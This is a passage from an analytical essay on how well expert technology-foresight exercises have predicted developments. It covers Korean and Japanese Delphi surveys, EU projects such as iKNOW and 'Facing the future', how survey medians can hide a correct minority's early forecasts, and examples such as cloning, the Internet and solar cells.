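Some of these may be misunderstandings rather than surprises. Respondents may have forecast when Korea would have a technology, while the committees dated its first appearance anywhere. The committees may also have accepted a simpler version than the respondents had in mind. But if the committees' verdicts are right, all 48 count as successes in the realization rate.

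The early arrivals were more common in the life sciences than in electronics. No item in agriculture, life science or medicine had a forecast date before 2005, so every miss of seven or more years in those fields was an early arrival. Ten of the 21 fully realized items in agriculture arrived that early, as did eight of the 21 in life science and medicine. In electronics and information, at most five of 26 did. These counts are stronger evidence than Japan's early life-science items, because they include only fully realized items.

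### Whether the leading experts do better

The German survey of 1993 repeated Japan's fifth survey, so a reviewer could apply Japan's later verdicts to the German answers. This would be a poor test of the German experts because the realization rate depends on which items are on the list. Germany's rate would be about the same as Japan's whatever its experts had answered, apart from differences over which items were due. To tell whether one group of experts knew more than the other, a reviewer would have to compare their forecast dates with the actual dates.

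Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, compared the two surveys soon after they came out. Experts in the two countries broadly agreed on when developments would happen, but differed on individual technologies. The agreement is some evidence that national circumstances did not determine the forecast dates, but both groups could have made the same mistake. Kuwahara and colleagues also warned that specialists tend to be optimistic about developments they work on, and advised organisers to encourage answers from well-informed people who do not work on them.

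Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined this problem with data from the German survey of 1993 and an Austrian one of 1998. Respondents in both surveys rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it higher were more optimistic. Business experts were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether a development would be realized, how innovative it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it. The effect was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones.

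Tichy attributes this to the experts being personally involved and underestimating how hard it is to make a technology work and get people to use it. He concludes that organisers should mix experts with different employers and levels of knowledge, which is easier in a large survey than in a small panel of specialists.

However, Tichy's study compares groups of forecasters with one another and does not check any forecast against what happened. If the leading experts expect a technology in 2005 and everyone else expects it in 2010, the experts may be too optimistic, or they may know about progress unknown to the others. The study makes the first explanation plausible, particularly for business experts with something to sell, but determining which is right would require comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

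The Korean review compared the forecast dates from all respondents together with those from respondents who rated their own expertise highest, and the results were mixed. For fully realized items from the 1994 survey, the dates from all respondents were within three years of the actual date 53 percent of the time, against 46 percent for the self-rated experts. For the 1999 survey, the self-rated experts were more accurate, at 50 percent against 44 percent for all respondents.

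The test's design may explain the reversal. It includes only items that had come true by 2010, which favours anyone who gives early dates, because it leaves out the technologies they wrongly expected by then. The effect should be larger for the 1999 survey, since only 11 years had passed. If Korea's top experts were more optimistic, as Tichy found in Germany and Austria, they had an advantage in both tests and still did worse in one, which modestly supports his advice to include people other than top experts.

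KISTEP concluded that organisers should reconsider whether to ask about expertise and make more use of respondents' confidence in their forecast dates, which the surveys recorded on a scale of 0 to 100. In the 1994 survey, 88 percent of the items with average confidence between 41 and 60 came true at least in part, compared with 62 percent of those at 20 or below. In the 1999 survey, the figures were 81 and 70 percent. Confidence was low in both surveys, with only one item in each scoring above 80.

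The experts had some idea which of their forecasts were shaky, so a ministry would do well to check the confidence score before relying on a date. But KISTEP goes too far in proposing to give more weight to confident respondents. It found that items with higher average confidence did better, which may partly be because they were nearer in time. This doesn't establish that the more confident people were right when respondents disagreed about the same item.

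### Obstacles that the experts underestimated

In 1994, Korean respondents also predicted what would hold each technology back. Social and cultural factors made up only 2 percent of their answers. When the committees later gave reasons why items had not fully come true, lack of demand and ethical problems together made up 12 percent. Money accounted for 31 percent of the respondents' answers and a shortage of researchers for 23 percent, compared with 12 and 9 percent of the committees' reasons.

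The two sets of categories do not match exactly, and the committees explained only failures, while the respondents were asked about every item. Still, the difference is large and is consistent with Tichy's view that experts underestimate how hard it is to get a technology into use. Another explanation is that researchers filling in a government questionnaire have a reason to mention funding.

The respondents also misjudged who would do the work. Nearly half of their answers favoured joint projects by companies, universities and public institutes, but the committees later credited such projects with 17 percent of the full successes and companies working alone with 26 percent. In information, electronics and communications, companies working alone accounted for more than half.

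### Lists of technologies without dates

The Finnish parliament has published lists of radical technologies. If such a list names technologies without dates or defined achievements, reviewers cannot calculate a realization rate and need another way to judge the list.

Park and colleagues suggest using patents and internet searches to check whether a listed technology has grown in importance. Their example is augmented reality, which the magazine MIT Technology Review had named a promising technology in 2007. Google searches for it were rare at the time and rose sharply from 2009, as smartphones spread. They also propose checking whether the number of patents is rising and whether ownership has moved from research institutes to companies. In *Development of post-evaluation model for future and emerging technology item* (2016), Kim, Lee and colleagues instead asked Korean specialists whether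 listed technologies had been realized, whether they were still promising, and how far they had developed.

These methods give an answer sooner than waiting twenty years for a forecast date. But search counts measure public attention, which can rise long before a technology works and then collapse. Asking whether something is "still promising" only produces another forecast, so a cure could pass every review even if it were judged fifteen years away each time.

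### Technologies missing from the Korean lists

KISTEP also asked its committees which technologies had become important by 2010 but appeared in neither survey. Their answers are close to the second list a reviewer needs to find misses. They included medicines targeted at individual patients, chemicals made from plant matter instead of oil, materials for solar and fuel cells, robots to care for elderly people, and exploration of the moon and deep space.

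The list cannot be used to calculate sensitivity because KISTEP did not define "important" or ask which important technologies the surveys had included. Several entries were still only forecasts in 2010, such as personal aircraft, cancer drugs without side effects, and a machine with at least 70 percent of an expert's intelligence, so their absence from the earlier surveys was not yet a miss. One evaluator said it was hard to assess a whole field after reviewing only part of it.

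Even so, the list helps correct another of KISTEP's findings. The arrival of an alternative technology accounted for only 3.5 percent of the reasons why items from the 1994 survey had not fully come true, and KISTEP concluded that few unexpected technologies had appeared. But, as in Japan, this figure leaves out any new technology that did not replace an item in the survey. A targeted cancer drug, for example, might not have replaced any.

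The evaluators blamed the omissions mainly on a failure to consider what society would need and on breakthroughs that produced entirely new technologies. KISTEP added that separate panels for each field had written the items, which made it hard to foresee technologies that combined several fields. From the third survey on, the organisers therefore started from future social needs and looked for technologies that could meet them.

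This may help with the first cause, but it could make the second worse. Choi and Choi report that 601 of the 652 items in the fourth survey were technologies expected to meet a social need. Only 51 came from asking where science was heading, which is where one would look for a breakthrough with no known use yet.

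## European Union foresight projects and what their evaluations measured

National surveys ask experts about a preset list of developments. Around 2010 the European Union funded several projects that tried to find what such lists leave out. *Experts say transformation needed to meet 2025 world challenges*, an article in the European Commission's research project database, CORDIS, reports that one part of the EU's research programme was spending about €30 million on forward-looking work. The projects' own reports and an EU-funded follow-up study measured how many people took part, what networks formed and whether policymakers used the results. These reports and the study did not compare the projects' content with later events, although at least two of the projects collected enough information to do so.

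### How the projects collected their material

The three-year iKNOW project, led by the University of Manchester, collected weak signals and wild cards. Its organisers thought the existing methods for detecting them were "woefully underdeveloped", according to CORDIS. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for iKNOW says that staff searched more than 3,000 EU-funded research projects, as well as blogs, news, journal articles and science fiction, and that volunteers added their own finds. Together they identified over 1,000 issues. Experts rated 60 wild cards and 60 weak signals in a Delphi survey, and the team wrote 44 "policy alerts" for officials.

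The EU-funded projects were convenient to examine but poorly suited to finding what policymakers had overlooked, because the Commission had already judged each of them worth funding.

Some of the wild cards reflected enthusiasms of the time. *iKnow Delphi 2.0 / National Survey* (Myllylä, Sajeva and colleagues, 2011) examined ten wild cards about food and energy for the Finnish part of the survey, and five of them involved algae. In one, algae fuel replaces oil by 2030, and in another, terrorists attack the algae plants. Investors then had high hopes for algae fuel, but it still supplies almost none of the world's energy. One of the Finnish weak signals was President Obama's goal of a million electric cars on American roads by 2015, which was not a faint sign because he had announced it publicly.

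Another project, SESTI (Scanning for Emerging Science and Technology Issues), tried two ways of scanning. In an exploratory scan, scanners collect signals with no particular issue in mind, and experts sort them into clusters that may amount to an emerging issue. In an issue-centred scan, scanners start from a document that already lays out a complete story, from a discovery to a large effect on society, and look for evidence that supports or contradicts that story.

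*On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, by Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues, reports that several of SESTI's tools disappointed. The team set up a wiki, but contributors sent links instead of writing articles, so the team abandoned it and collected links on Twitter. A survey of experts mostly turned up material that was already available elsewhere. Text-mining software picked out phrases that occurred often, so what it found was already fairly well known. Language models do not depend on counting phrases, so this finding may no longer hold. SESTI's expert reviewers, who searched the web, were useful at every stage.

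The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, ran the 2009 exercise "Facing the future" for a group of policy advisers inside the Commission. The exercise relied on earlier foresight. *Facing the future* (Boden, Cagnin and colleagues, 2010) reports that reviewers drew about 400 issues from 129 published studies that looked to 2025 and beyond. A later article, also titled *Facing the future* (Könnölä, Salo and colleagues), reports that some 270 experts then scored 381 issues from one to seven for relevance to EU policy, novelty, and probability of occurring by 2025.

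The organisers ranked the issues in three ways. The first ranking favoured issues that scored high on all three criteria, with relevance given the most weight. The second favoured issues on which the experts disagreed. The third favoured rare events by subtracting the average probability score from eight, so that a 2 became a 6, and giving this reversed score the most weight. "A major war by 2020" came near the top of its field in the third ranking.

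A two-day workshop of officials and outside experts then combined the issues into 22 challenges, and finally into three: the use of natural resources, adaptation to social change, and better governance. Combining issues this way could easily remove a specific warning. One proposal treated the major war as part of a broader conflict over scarce water and food, which would have been little help in preparing for Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

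The Commission's 2019 list of 100 "radical innovation breakthroughs" dealt more directly with technology. Researchers in Germany, Romania and Finland used software to search recent scientific and technical literature, had panels of experts filter the results, and added findings from other foresight projects. Fraunhofer ISI's *RIBRI* describes this partly automated search as the first of its kind at EU level. *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future* (Warnke, Cuhls and colleagues, 2019) lists 87 technologies and 13 social innovations, and assesses how mature the technologies are, how widely people will use them by 2038, and how strong Europe is in each.

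### What the evaluations counted

iKNOW's final report measures the project's impact largely by activity. The project had 1,700 members, and its website had 142,842 page views in 2010 and 2011, with visits lasting 50 minutes on average. The German weekly Die Zeit wrote about it, and Google Scholar listed 15 articles that referred to it. These numbers could have been exactly the same if all 44 alerts had been worthless.

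The SESTI team judged its methods by what policymakers needed to know: where a signal came from, how it was connected with others, whether a government or company already had a strategy for it, and what it meant for policy. A method can meet all of these reasonable criteria and still miss most of what later becomes important. Testing for such misses would require returning to the issues years later. The issue-centred method includes a similar step, in which scanners are supposed to keep following the signals to see whether an issue "evolves or dissolves".

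The European Foresight Platform, an EU-funded network that started work around 2010, looked at a wider range of exercises. It revisited some of the 160 that an earlier network had summarised and interviewed organisers, clients and participants. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for the platform, the interviewers asked whether the foresight had made a difference and whether anyone had carried out its recommendations. The interviewees had reason to remember the exercises favourably, but participants in the platform's workshops still complained that policymakers hardly used foresight, or used it mainly to support choices they had made for other reasons.

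An evaluation that measures influence also tends to reward familiar topics. At SESTI's workshops on energy, health and cognitive enhancement, participants rated some issues as very important, but policymakers doubted that anyone would take them up because they did not fit current agendas. Issues did better when they were linked to something the policymakers were already following. Amanatidou and colleagues describe the problem as one of timing. The evidence for a new signal is too weak to persuade anyone, and by the time it is strong enough, it may be too late to prevent the harm. A team that wants to show influence therefore has good reason to choose topics that policymakers already partly know about, even though those are the topics on which they least need a warning.

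### Obstacles to scoring the content

One obstacle to checking these projects' accuracy is their long time horizon. iKNOW held its final conference in October 2011, but its issues concerned the years up to 2020 and beyond, and the 2019 list extends to 2038. When the funding ends, the team moves on to other work, and nobody is responsible for checking the results later.

Many foresight projects are also hard to evaluate because they give no dates or probabilities, but "Facing the future" gave both. Its organisers put the issues online, and 2025 is now over. A reviewer who had the experts' ratings could divide the 381 issues into thirds by probability score and ask judges who had not seen the scores which issues had come true. If the ratings were informative, more issues in the top third should have come true than in the bottom third. The seven-point scale is precise enough for this comparison,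 but it cannot show whether events that experts considered 20 percent likely happened 20 percent of the time.

Wild cards are harder to score because most of them should never happen. If each of iKNOW's 60 wild cards had an independent 5 percent chance of occurring, we would expect about three to occur, and there would be about a 5 percent chance that none did. Experts who gave each one a 5 percent chance could therefore have judged very well even if 57 never happened. Scoring the list requires the experts' estimates of likelihood, which the iKNOW survey did ask for. In Finland, respondents rated the likelihood of "A Killer Water Filter" as high in both the short and the long term, although wild cards are supposed to be unlikely. But the project's longer period was "beyond 2020", with no end date, so nobody can show that a forecast for it was wrong.

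The wording of some alerts also makes them hard to assess. Reasonable people could disagree about whether alerts titled "Nervous breakdown of society" and "The rise of a new world" have come true, whereas a reviewer can easily check whether the EU has admitted Israel and Palestine, as another alert imagines.

### Three outputs compared with later events

The table compares what three EU outputs contained with developments that later mattered. Because it covers only selected documents, and the developments were chosen with hindsight in 2026, it cannot be used to estimate what share of important developments EU foresight as a whole anticipated.

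| | Pandemic | Language models | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Facing the future" final report (2010) | Names swine flu as an imminent threat | Puts AI in a list of "Web 3.0" features | Absent from its discussion of the life sciences |
| Titles of iKNOW's 44 alerts (2011) | "Killer Virus" | None | None |
| Titles on the list of 100 breakthroughs (2019) | "Genomic Vaccines" | "Chatbots", "Speech Recognition", "Computational Creativity" | "Gene editing" |

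Swine flu was spreading around the world in 2009, while both earlier projects were at work, which makes their documents less prescient about the pandemic than they look. "Killer Virus" would have fitted almost any serious outbreak. Boden and colleagues sensibly called for institutions that could cope with pandemics. They also described natural catastrophes and failed states as potential sources of pandemics, whereas the first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, a large and prosperous Chinese city.

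Hindsight can make other titles look better than they were. The iKNOW alert "3D media trustworthily copying reality" could describe deepfakes, but it would have suited 3D television, which manufacturers were promoting in 2011, just as well. The scenarios for Russia that Boden and colleagues collected from the World Economic Forum have the same problem. In the optimistic one Russia strengthens its ties with the EU, in the moderate one it is a reliable supplier of oil, and in the pessimistic one it tries to recreate an imperialist state. The third now seems perceptive, but the report did not present it as more likely than the other two.

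Numerical forecasts are harder to reinterpret with hindsight. Boden and colleagues repeated a 2004 OECD estimate that 2.5 billion people would use satellite navigation in 2020. By then more than three billion people had smartphones, nearly all of which could receive the signals. The report also cited a common expectation that China would become the leading exporter in 2025, but China overtook Germany as the largest exporter of goods in 2009, the year of the study. A forecast that about three quarters of EU jobs would be in services by 2020 was roughly right. Three statements are a small sample, but the two misses suggest that scanning other people's reports risks repeating outdated estimates. The OECD estimate predates the iPhone, and Boden and colleagues repeated it after smartphones had arrived.

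The 2010 report does not mention gene editing, which is understandable because biologists published the CRISPR method that made it cheap and simple only in 2012. The final report also leaves out most of the 381 issues the experts rated, so a missing topic may still have been on the longer list.

The 2019 list did much better, partly because it came later. Gene editing was well known by then, and in November 2018 a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of babies with edited genes. Including gene editing in the list was sensible but gave no early warning.

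Genomic vaccines, made from DNA or RNA, were a more impressive choice. Regulators authorised the first RNA vaccines against COVID-19 in December 2020, 19 months after the team finished its manuscript. But although genomic vaccines were among the 100 entries, they were not among the eight technologies that Warnke and colleagues listed as moving especially fast, so an official who read only the short list would have missed them. The eight included thermoelectric paint, methane hydrate and 4D printing, as well as warfare drones, which have since become central to the war in Ukraine.

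Warnke and colleagues were right to put AI first in their recommendations, three and a half years before the release of ChatGPT. However, their list of breakthroughs has no separate entry for language models. It assesses chatbots, speech recognition, emotion recognition and computational creativity as separate breakthroughs, but a few years later a single model could do much of this work. This generality was a large part of the discontinuity, and a list that divides AI by application is badly suited to showing it. The list also placed Europe in a leading position in chatbots, but American and Chinese companies now make the most capable ones. That mistake could matter more to a government deciding where to invest than whether the list included chatbots.

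Finally, the entries are so broad that the list is unlikely to miss a breakthrough. One entry is "Artificial Intelligence", so almost any advance in the field would count as a hit. The list also includes flying cars, asteroid mining and underwater living, which may prove to be false alarms, but a final count won't be possible until 2038.

### Whether the projects changed policy

The organisers of these projects could fairly say that they never set out to predict events, and that the projects changed what policymakers discussed and how they worked. There is some evidence of both effects. Könnölä and colleagues, some of whom ran "Facing the future", point out that the Commission cited the project's final report in its 2010 plan for an "Innovation Union", when describing the grand challenges that European policy should address. Participants were also pleased with the workshop, and officials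 said that hearing from other departments had helped them see problems differently.

Foresight projects also had a formal route into the research budget. The European Commission's *European forward-looking activities* (2011) describes a seminar that the Commission organised to help prepare the impact assessment for the next EU research programme. More than sixty foresight practitioners and stakeholders discussed the programme there, and the proceedings include a chapter on iKNOW. The resulting programme, Horizon 2020, devoted much of its money to "societal challenges", an approach that foresight groups had promoted for several years.

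The strongest evidence that the projects built capacity comes from outside the EU institutions. Shortly before iKNOW ended, Britain's Centre for Workforce Intelligence asked for a version of the project's scanning system to help plan staffing in health and social care. A company that grew out of the project took on the work. A request from a public body with a practical problem is better evidence of the tool's value than page views are.

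This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the projects as a waste of money. But a citation doesn't show that the policy would have been different without the report, especially since officials often look for support for decisions they have already made. The influence was also greatest on subjects that were already familiar. The seminar's main conclusions named climate change, energy, ageing and the depletion of natural resources, all of which were already prominent in European politics. The examples show that foresight can help policymakers organise their response to known problems, but not that it found an unknown one early enough to matter.

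### The permanent institutions

Permanent bodies now do much of the EU's foresight. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) runs exercises for the rest of the Commission and with other institutions. For its scenarios of the EU's place in the world in 2040, it held workshops with staff from the European Parliament, the Council and several other EU bodies. The JRC also scans for new technologies. The Living Library's *Everybody is looking into the future* describes a joint project with the European Innovation Council, which funds new companies. The project listed 106 signals and trends and, like "Facing the future", drew on a review of existing reports.

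In 2020 the Commission also began publishing annual strategic foresight reports. The *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* (2021) describes global trends, then discusses their implications for the EU's position in the world and its future policies.

The EU institutions also study long-term trends together through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), which publishes a separate series of reports around the time new leaders take office. The Joint Research Centre describes the latest, *Global Trends to 2040*, as a guide for the leaders who would emerge from the 2024 European elections. The report states that it does not predict the future. An earlier report looked ahead to 2030, and European Sources Online's *Global Trends to 2030* lists "a transformative industrial and technological revolution" among its main trends. That trend is so broad that events by 2030 could hardly prove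 it wrong.

Permanent institutions remove one obstacle to scoring forecasts because they still exist when the target year arrives. The JRC ran "Facing the future", so it is well placed to find the 2009 ratings and compare them with what happened by 2025. For its 106 newer signals, it could decide now what would count as an important development and in which year to check.

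## How repeated expert surveys handled breakthroughs

Reviews of old forecasts count how many Delphi items came true, but they don't trace how individual experts' answers became the published result. This matters for breakthroughs because usually only a few people see one coming. Most national surveys publish the median year and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and a few experts' answers have little effect on either.

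### How a correct minority disappears

Suppose ten experts estimate in 2000 when a technology will arrive, and it arrives in 2005. Two know the relevant research well and answer 2004 and 2005. The other eight give dates from 2012 to 2035. The organisers send everyone the median and the range, and in the second round six of the ten move their estimates toward the median.

| Round | Answers, earliest first | Median | Middle half |
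|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2004, 2005, 2012, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035 | 2019 | 2012–2025 |
| Second | 2010, 2012, 2015, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2020, 2022, 2025, 2030 | 2019 | 2015–2022 |

The published forecast is 2019, with a range of 2015 to 2022, so a ministry would not learn that anyone had expected the technology by 2005. Even in the first round, the median would still have been 2019 if the two early experts had both answered 2001 or both answered 2017, because a median depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it. In the second round, no expert gave a date before 2010, so even someone who obtained all ten final answers could not find the original warning.

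There is still a good argument for using the median. Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method* that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. In the example it misses by 14 years, but five of the ten experts miss by more. So a ministry that cannot tell which experts know most does at least as well using the median as picking an expert at random. The median also keeps one eccentric answer from distorting the forecast.

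A ministry deciding whether to prepare for a technology needs to know how likely it is to arrive soon, which the median survey answer doesn't show. If preparation costs €10 million and would prevent €100 million of damage from an early arrival, it is worthwhile once the chance of an early arrival exceeds 10 percent. If two experts out of ten expect an early arrival, that doesn't establish a 20 percent chance, since both may be wrong for the same reason, but it is a good reason to ask them what they know.

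Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but until 1986 all known ones had to be colder than about −250°C. That year researchers found a ceramic that worked at a higher temperature, and by early 1987 others had made one that could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that experts had answered a Japanese Delphi survey a few months before the 1986 discovery. Some suggested in their comments that high-temperature superconductors might come early, but the survey's combined result could not reflect these comments.

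This is the best evidence that a Delphi survey's results can leave out a correct warning that some respondents gave. It doesn't show that officials should act on every early forecast. Testing that would require counting, in the original questionnaires, how often small groups that gave early dates were right and how often they were too optimistic.

### What changed between rounds in Japan's tenth survey

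NISTEP tried to avoid this problem in its tenth survey, in 2014. In earlier surveys it had used the first-round answers only as feedback for the second round. This time it based its main analysis on the first round to keep the full range of opinion. It still ran a second round, which let Yokoo and Koshiba measure the effect of asking twice.

The survey had 932 items. In September 4,309 people answered, and in October 1,933 of them answered again. The table shows the percentage of items for which the group's dates moved by more than a year between rounds.

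| Change in the second round | Technical realization | Social realization |
|---|---|---|
| Median later | 22 | 25 |
| Median earlier | 6 | 6 |
| Lower quartile later | 29 | 47 |
| Upper quartile earlier | 21 | 27 |
| Range narrower | 41 | 57 |

The median forecast date moved later for more than a fifth of the items, mostly by two or three years, and the range narrowed for about half. The early end of the range moved later more often than the late end moved earlier, especially for social realization.

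Some of this change occurred because respondents dropped out between rounds. More than half of the first-round respondents did not return, and on many items they had given earlier dates than those who stayed. Among those who answered both rounds, the median date for technical realization moved later for 16 percent of items and earlier for 8 percent, and the range narrowed for 38 percent. Yokoo and Koshiba found larger differences between the people who stayed and those who left than between the two rounds. Earlier Japanese surveys had kept more than 80 percent of their respondents, so dropout was less of a problem.

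Most people who answered twice kept their original dates, with 85 percent of the answers on technical realization unchanged. But about a fifth of the answers that had dated a technology to 2020 or earlier moved later, and about a fifth of those for 2031 or after moved earlier, usually by five years or more. An official looking for early warning needs the very early answers and can ignore the very late ones.

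For 65 percent of the items, which covered eight fields, the first-round median date for technical realization was exactly 2020 or 2025. The experts were evidently thinking in round numbers, so a shift of two or three years may be weak evidence of when a technology will arrive.

Reviewers should now be able to test whether the second round made the forecasts more accurate. The first-round median for technical realization was 2025 or earlier for 93 percent of the items, so those forecasts are due. NISTEP has the results of both rounds. If reviewers established when each technology arrived, they could check which round's median was closer.

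Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that asking experts twice may still be useful for emerging developments, because few people know them well and even those few are likely to disagree. This is questionable because, when knowledge is scarce, the person with the unusual answer is more likely than usual to know something the others don't, and showing everyone the median doesn't spread that knowledge. Yokoo and Koshiba also suggest adding workshops and interviews, which seems better because it would let that person explain their answer.

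### Whether agreement makes forecasts more accurate

Early experiments gave the Delphi method modest support. In 1968, Dalkey ran several Delphi rounds with students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They estimated figures that they did not know but the experimenters could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment with 20 questions, the group's median became more accurate on eight, became less accurate on four, and stayed equally accurate on the other eight. Across all the experiments, the second-round medians were better more often than not, but the improvement was small.

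Later results, reviewed by Rowe and Wright in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), were mostly in the same direction. Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of consulting a group, and warned that the laboratory versions differed in important ways from the method as originally conceived.

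Results from experiments with almanac questions may not carry over to national surveys about breakthroughs. Many students know a little about the number of telephones in Africa, so combining their answers partly cancels their errors. But the most important fact about a coming breakthrough may be an unpublished result known to one laboratory. If everyone else starts from the same textbook, they will tend to make the same mistake, and combining their answers will not correct it. Even on almanac questions, Dalkey found larger errors than he would have expected if the answers had scattered randomly around the truth.

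He also found that groups whose first answers were close together tended to be more accurate. A narrow range is therefore some evidence of accuracy when people answer independently, but weaker evidence after they have seen the median, because some will have moved toward it without learning anything new about the subject.

The RAND Corporation, where the Delphi method began, also published a harsh critique of it, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman argued that organisers collect hurried guesses about vaguely worded events and then push the group to agree. He timed himself as a panelist in a Bell Canada survey and took 65 minutes to answer 207 questions, or 19 seconds each. He told the survey's director that he had no confidence in his own answers. He also objected to charts that show only the middle half of the responses, because they make experts look more united than they are.

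Sackman used an experiment from the 1930s to show how easily feedback can mislead people. Participants estimated the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. Of those who saw the correct figures for past years, 83 percent gave an estimate between 30,000 and 40,000. Another group saw figures that were five times too high, and 76 percent of them answered between 150,000 and 200,000. The comparison with Delphi is imperfect because the experimenter made up the false figures, while Delphi panelists see their own group's median. But if that median is badly wrong, as it may be just before a breakthrough, the effect could be similar. Sackman also mentions a Delphi panel on the 1952 presidential election, whose seven members converged on Adlai Stevenson after four rounds, although Dwight Eisenhower won easily.

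Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi surveys until someone had validated them. This goes too far for questions on which many people have some relevant knowledge, given the experiments Rowe and Wright later reviewed. His criticism of hurried answers still applies to large surveys, though NISTEP has reduced the problem. In its ninth survey, each respondent typically answered 40 to 70 percent of the items in a field. In the tenth, respondents chose narrower subjects and answered about 14 items on average.

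Anonymity protects Delphi panelists from a domineering colleague, but Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research in social psychology that panelists can still feel pressure to agree. They add that panelists may treat another member's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023), Bolger, Rowe and colleagues tested how people respond to a majority that disagrees with them. They asked 252 people recruited online to answer ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, then showed each person a set of answers, two thirds of them different from their own, along with reasons. The number of answers shown affected how often people changed their minds, but not how much their accuracy improved. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often,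 while initial confidence made no detectable difference. If experts behave the same way, an open-minded specialist who correctly predicts an early date for a breakthrough may be especially likely to abandon that prediction when most others disagree.

Sharing panelists' reasons is the best protection against this, because a panelist who learns why someone expects an early breakthrough can judge the argument. In the 1964 RAND study, Gordon and Helmer asked panelists with unusual answers for their reasons. But *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) found that organisers of large surveys seldom asked for reasons, and that when they did, there were problems with how they summarised them and presented them to the other participants. It also found weaknesses in the numerical feedback and in the reporting of final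 answers.

These surveys had about 2,000 participants on average and as many as 450 items. Belton and colleagues suspect that political aims, such as showing that many experts took part, explain some of the design choices. It is also hard to read and summarise thousands of comments on hundreds of items. A smaller survey that asks participants for their reasons might give better warning than a large one that doesn't, even though it would look less representative.

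Another remedy is to ask only specialists. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, concluded that this would make Japan's fifth survey more reliable. They wrote before most of its forecasts were due, so they could not check the dates against events. Specialists may also be too optimistic about their own work.

Still, specialists have little influence in a mixed group, as the tenth survey shows. An average item had 64 first-round respondents, of whom 10 to 20 percent, or about six to 13 people, rated their expertise as high. Because they made up less than a quarter of the respondents, the published range could have begun after all of their dates, even if all of them had expected a breakthrough within five years. Organisers could keep the large survey and avoid this by publishing the specialists' answers separately.

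### Four ways to miss a breakthrough

Medians and repeated rounds affect only the forecast dates of developments on the questionnaire. Forecasters can also leave a development out, foresee a function people will want but name the wrong technology for it, or foresee the technology but badly underestimate its scale. The table sorts some well-documented cases by their main error.

| Development | What forecasters expected | What happened | Main error |
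|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned livestock | 2015 (Japan's sixth survey) | Dolly, announced in 1997 | Dated too late |
| World data network | ISDN, by 2004 (fifth survey) | The Internet | Right function, wrong technology |
| Better solar cells | Amorphous silicon, by 1998 and then 2004 (fourth and fifth surveys) | Cheap crystalline silicon | Right function, wrong technology |
| Personal mobile phones | A market of about $2 billion in 2000 (Economic Planning Agency) | About $10 billion in 1999 | Right technology, wrong scale |
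| Medicines targeted at individual patients | Nothing (first two Korean surveys) | Important by 2010, according to Korean reviewers | Not listed |

These cases are memorable, so they don't show how common each kind of error is. But when Japan's reviewers sorted the failed items by cause, they found that choosing the wrong technology was not rare.

Dolly the sheep was born in July 1996 and announced seven months later, so she was probably already alive when experts answered Japan's sixth survey. She was the only success in 277 attempts, which arguably did not amount to a working technology. Even measured from July 1998, when Japanese researchers produced two calves from an adult cow's cells, the survey's cloning forecast was about 17 years too late.

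Yokoo calls this a typical case of a survey's median hiding the views of a far-sighted minority. That may be right, but the published forecast doesn't show that such a minority existed. Experiments on mice in the early 1980s had failed so thoroughly that many embryologists thought it impossible to clone a mammal from an adult cell. If all the respondents shared this belief, publishing every answer would not have helped. In the superconductor case, by contrast, some respondents wrote that a breakthrough might come early, so reporting the answers differently could have preserved the warning.

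Japanese experts described many of the services people now use on the Internet, but they got the technology wrong. In 1971 they forecast a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels in real time by 1980, and direct access to foreign databases by 1987. In 1987 they expected people throughout Japan to be trading second-hand goods over a network by 1994. In 1992 they forecast that by 2005, the year YouTube opened, people would widely use an electronic library to search for and view books, films and television programmes.

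Some of these dates were very accurate, but none of the items Yokoo lists describes a single open network that could carry all these services and let anyone start a new one. The experts treated bookings, databases, second-hand trade and film libraries as separate systems. This made the individual services easy to date, but it left out much of what made the Internet a discontinuity.

Two similar forecasts show that naming a specific technology can affect whether a forecast is judged correct. In 1982 the experts forecast an international data network covering almost every country, which users could reach directly from Japan's own network by 1994. In 1992 they forecast almost the same thing for 2004, but specified an ISDN network. Yokoo lists the 1982 item among the realized examples. The 1992 item was among the hundred most important forecasts due by 2009, and the reviewers judged it a failure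 because another technology had replaced ISDN.

The solar items followed a similar course. In 1971 the experts forecast materials that would convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and the reviewers judged this realized. In 1982 they forecast practical cells of amorphous silicon, which can be deposited in thin layers, with an efficiency above 8 percent, and this also came true. Every survey from 1987 to 2005 included large-area amorphous cells with an efficiency above 20 percent, but these had still not arrived at the end of 2009. In the ninth survey, the organisers kept the 20 percent target for thin-film cells but no longer named the material.

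Meanwhile, manufacturers had made solar power cheap mainly by mass-producing ordinary crystalline silicon cells. An item from 1977 was a better guide to this drop in price than the later items on amorphous silicon. The experts forecast efficient solar materials at a thousandth of the 1977 price or less by 1995. That date was far too early, so the forecast had not come true when the reviewers checked it, but the price of solar modules has since fallen several hundredfold.

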